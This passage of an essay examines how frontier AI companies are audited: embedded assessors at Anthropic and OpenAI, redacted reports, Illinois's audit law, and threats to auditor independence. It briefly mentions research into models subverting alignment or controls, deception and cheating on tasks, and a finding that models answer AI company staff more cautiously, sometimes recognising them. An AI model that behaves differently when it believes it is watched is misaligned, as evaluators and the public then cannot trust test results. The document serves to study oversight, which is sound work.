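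An auditor who examines only a company's flagship product may also miss riskier internal research models or versions made for particular customers. Or the company may add a tool or relax a filter a week after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when one of them changes.

### When an audit becomes another form

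In Burnat and Davidson's economic model, an independent audit makes a vendor work harder because it produces evidence that the vendor can't restrict. An audit adds little if the company can choose the auditor, narrow the questions and edit the answers. The standard can also be the weak point, since all five DNA-software validations met theirs when it was interpreted generously.

Brundage and colleagues expect rigid standards to lead to box-ticking and flexible ones to let companies shop for an agreeable auditor. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change as models do. They also want an independent body to inspect auditors and revoke the credentials of bad ones. They base this idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

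Such a body could have the same problem. Michael Power's work on auditing suggests that inspectors would check whether auditors keep tidy files. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which is harder to satisfy with paperwork. But two auditors who use the same poor prompt would agree. The body could instead give each auditor a practice model with a hidden dangerous ability and publish how many auditors found it.

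Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. This would help with missing results, because refusing to share a test log would count against the company.

### Internal audit functions

Listed companies and banks usually also have internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers they review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could do the same. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risks adequately.

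Internal auditors are well placed to find omitted results because they can see commercially sensitive records without negotiating redactions, and they are still there when the next model comes out. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive on staff brings in outside specialists and controls who sees what.

Audits can examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, meaning who decides what and how staff raise concerns. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and are most likely to delay a release. Governance audits cost little, stay current longer and rarely disrupt work. A company that cared mainly about cost and convenience would therefore audit its committees but not its biology tests, and could still truthfully tell its board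 that it had an internal audit function.

Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite similar doubts about whether internal auditors can stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Even a good internal auditor reports to the board, and the public learns only what the company decides to publish.

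### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for using them. Evaluators used to test the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in.

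In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared the six METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and limits more of what they can publish.

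OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | Access | Subject | What the company can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
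| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto. Anthropic can redact set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limits on what they can see | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Confidential material, but Apollo Research can describe the limits on its work |
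| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Confidential material |

These terms come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Of the three, Transluce's job is closest to catching documentation theater, because it is judging whether the company's own tests are any good. But it is reviewing alignment tests, and none of the three is primarily rerunning a developer's biological or cyber evaluations to see whether the scores should have been higher.

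Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive conclusion. The limits became public early because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions. Without that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report in the spring as a sign that there was nothing to find.

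An embedded assessor with a company account might also see slightly better behavior than a customer would. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, and newer ones no longer do.

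### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR published its first long assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

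METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the assessors could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

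Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. The terms it described in October are narrower and limit redactions to set categories. A later report under those terms might keep more of its evidence, although information about training and computing power could still fall into one of the categories.

The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside scientist could have helped choose among them. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, and Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

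Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, so for them the result is close to an attestation. That is still much better than relying on Anthropic's own account, since METR had already shown that it would publish criticism of the company.

### Audits that companies must buy or have promised to buy

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Illinois will be the first American state to make audits compulsory. A law signed in July requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

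The value of these audits will depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its safety framework would pass a company that tests poorly but promised little. An auditor who reruns the tests with better elicitation could reveal the poor testing. Independence could also mean anything from owning no shares in the company to being chosen and paid by someone else.

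Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit would reach some models only after millions of people had used them, unless the auditor also reviewed each release.

The federal commitment has an earlier deadline and looser terms. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026. In December they agreed on dates, and each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract.

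The deadlines also come in an odd order. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place, a month after they hire the auditor. An auditor who started work at once would have no agreed standard to audit those controls against. OpenAI has already presented its four embedded assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The deadline may therefore change little at OpenAI or Anthropic and matter more at companies with no such arrangement.

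### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a good audit can become a ritual if nobody acts on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, is the largest attempt to measure this. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be credible safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks.

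Of these, 179 met the criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They documented some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

The 86 percent is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the outside evaluation, so a company that quietly fixed the problem looks the same as one that did nothing. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is little public evidence of consistent responses. Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he had already argued for stronger outside scrutiny.

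The figure still shows a weakness in publishing findings without follow-up. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for response, remediation and follow-up. Even a modest rule would help, such as giving a developer 30 days to state publicly whether it had fixed each finding, disputed it or accepted the risk, and why. The next auditor could then check whether any claimed fix existed.

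### What can compromise an auditor

The oldest threat to an auditor's independence is being paid by the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they note that an auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. In other fields, a client becomes a concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Few companies build frontier models, so that level is hard to stay below. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17 percent of its fees from each if they paid equally. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that don't depend on the audited company.

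METR avoids part of the problem, since it took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. It did accept free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its home page that companies it has worked with have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens are a much weaker tie than a fee. The access probably matters more, because an evaluator that loses it has little to evaluate.

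In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. The charge about revocable access is the strongest, and it undermines Anthropic's comparison with banking. A bank cannot send its examiners home, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. The charge about closeness is harder to reconcile with METR's published reviews, which criticized Anthropic's evidence and disclosed the scale of the redactions.

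Working in the same office could weaken that independence over time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Embedding gives assessors that access, even though it may compromise them. OpenAI's rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods may help, and a company could also rotate its assessors.

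Expertise is scarce too. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include a counterpart for each role on the development team, because auditors need to understand the work they audit. METR's team at Anthropic worked for about 27 person-weeks, enough to study one question in some depth but far too little to cover a whole company. A small team may also lack the elicitation skill needed to beat the developer's scores.

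Negotiated scope may be the least visible threat. An honest, skilled auditor can still miss the omitted biology test if the contract covers only cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as issues emerge, and want the audit report to list every exclusion, including any refusal of access, with the reason for it.

### Objections to relying on audits

Developers defend limits mainly on grounds of confidentiality. Anthropic points out that some relevant information could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. Its answer is to let a few evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The argument is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that deep access creates risks of leaks, theft, and information passing between companies that share an auditor. That last risk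 is a practical one, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But confidentiality does not justify preventing an assessor from saying that the company has withheld something, or from giving the full report to a government body that can keep it secret.

Amodei has written that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Edwards doubts that this rule will hold, since she expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. The rule would be easier to trust if someone other than the company settled disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, or a standard-setting body once one exists.

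Ajeya Cotra raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could form their own views and readers could tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. The November redactions fell well short of that level of openness.

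Cotra's objection is weaker for dangerous capability evaluations. A claim such as "The model scored 41 percent and is below our threshold" is precise enough that an auditor could disprove it if it were false. But readers could learn almost nothing from a passed audit of a vaguer promise, such as one to manage risks responsibly.

Skeptics of mandatory audits can also point to the shortage of auditors. If the law requires every large developer to buy an audit before there are enough qualified auditors, companies will hire whoever is available. New York's bias audits show how little a compulsory audit may reveal. Cost is a weaker objection because $1 million for an AAL-2 audit is trivial for the largest companies, though it would burden a small developer more.

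A legal duty would still address Gyges's main complaint, because a company could no longer end the scrutiny whenever it liked. It would work best if the law also required the auditor to try to raise the developer's scores, and if the state checked beforehand that the auditor could do so. Illinois has a little over a year to find such auditors before its first audits are due.
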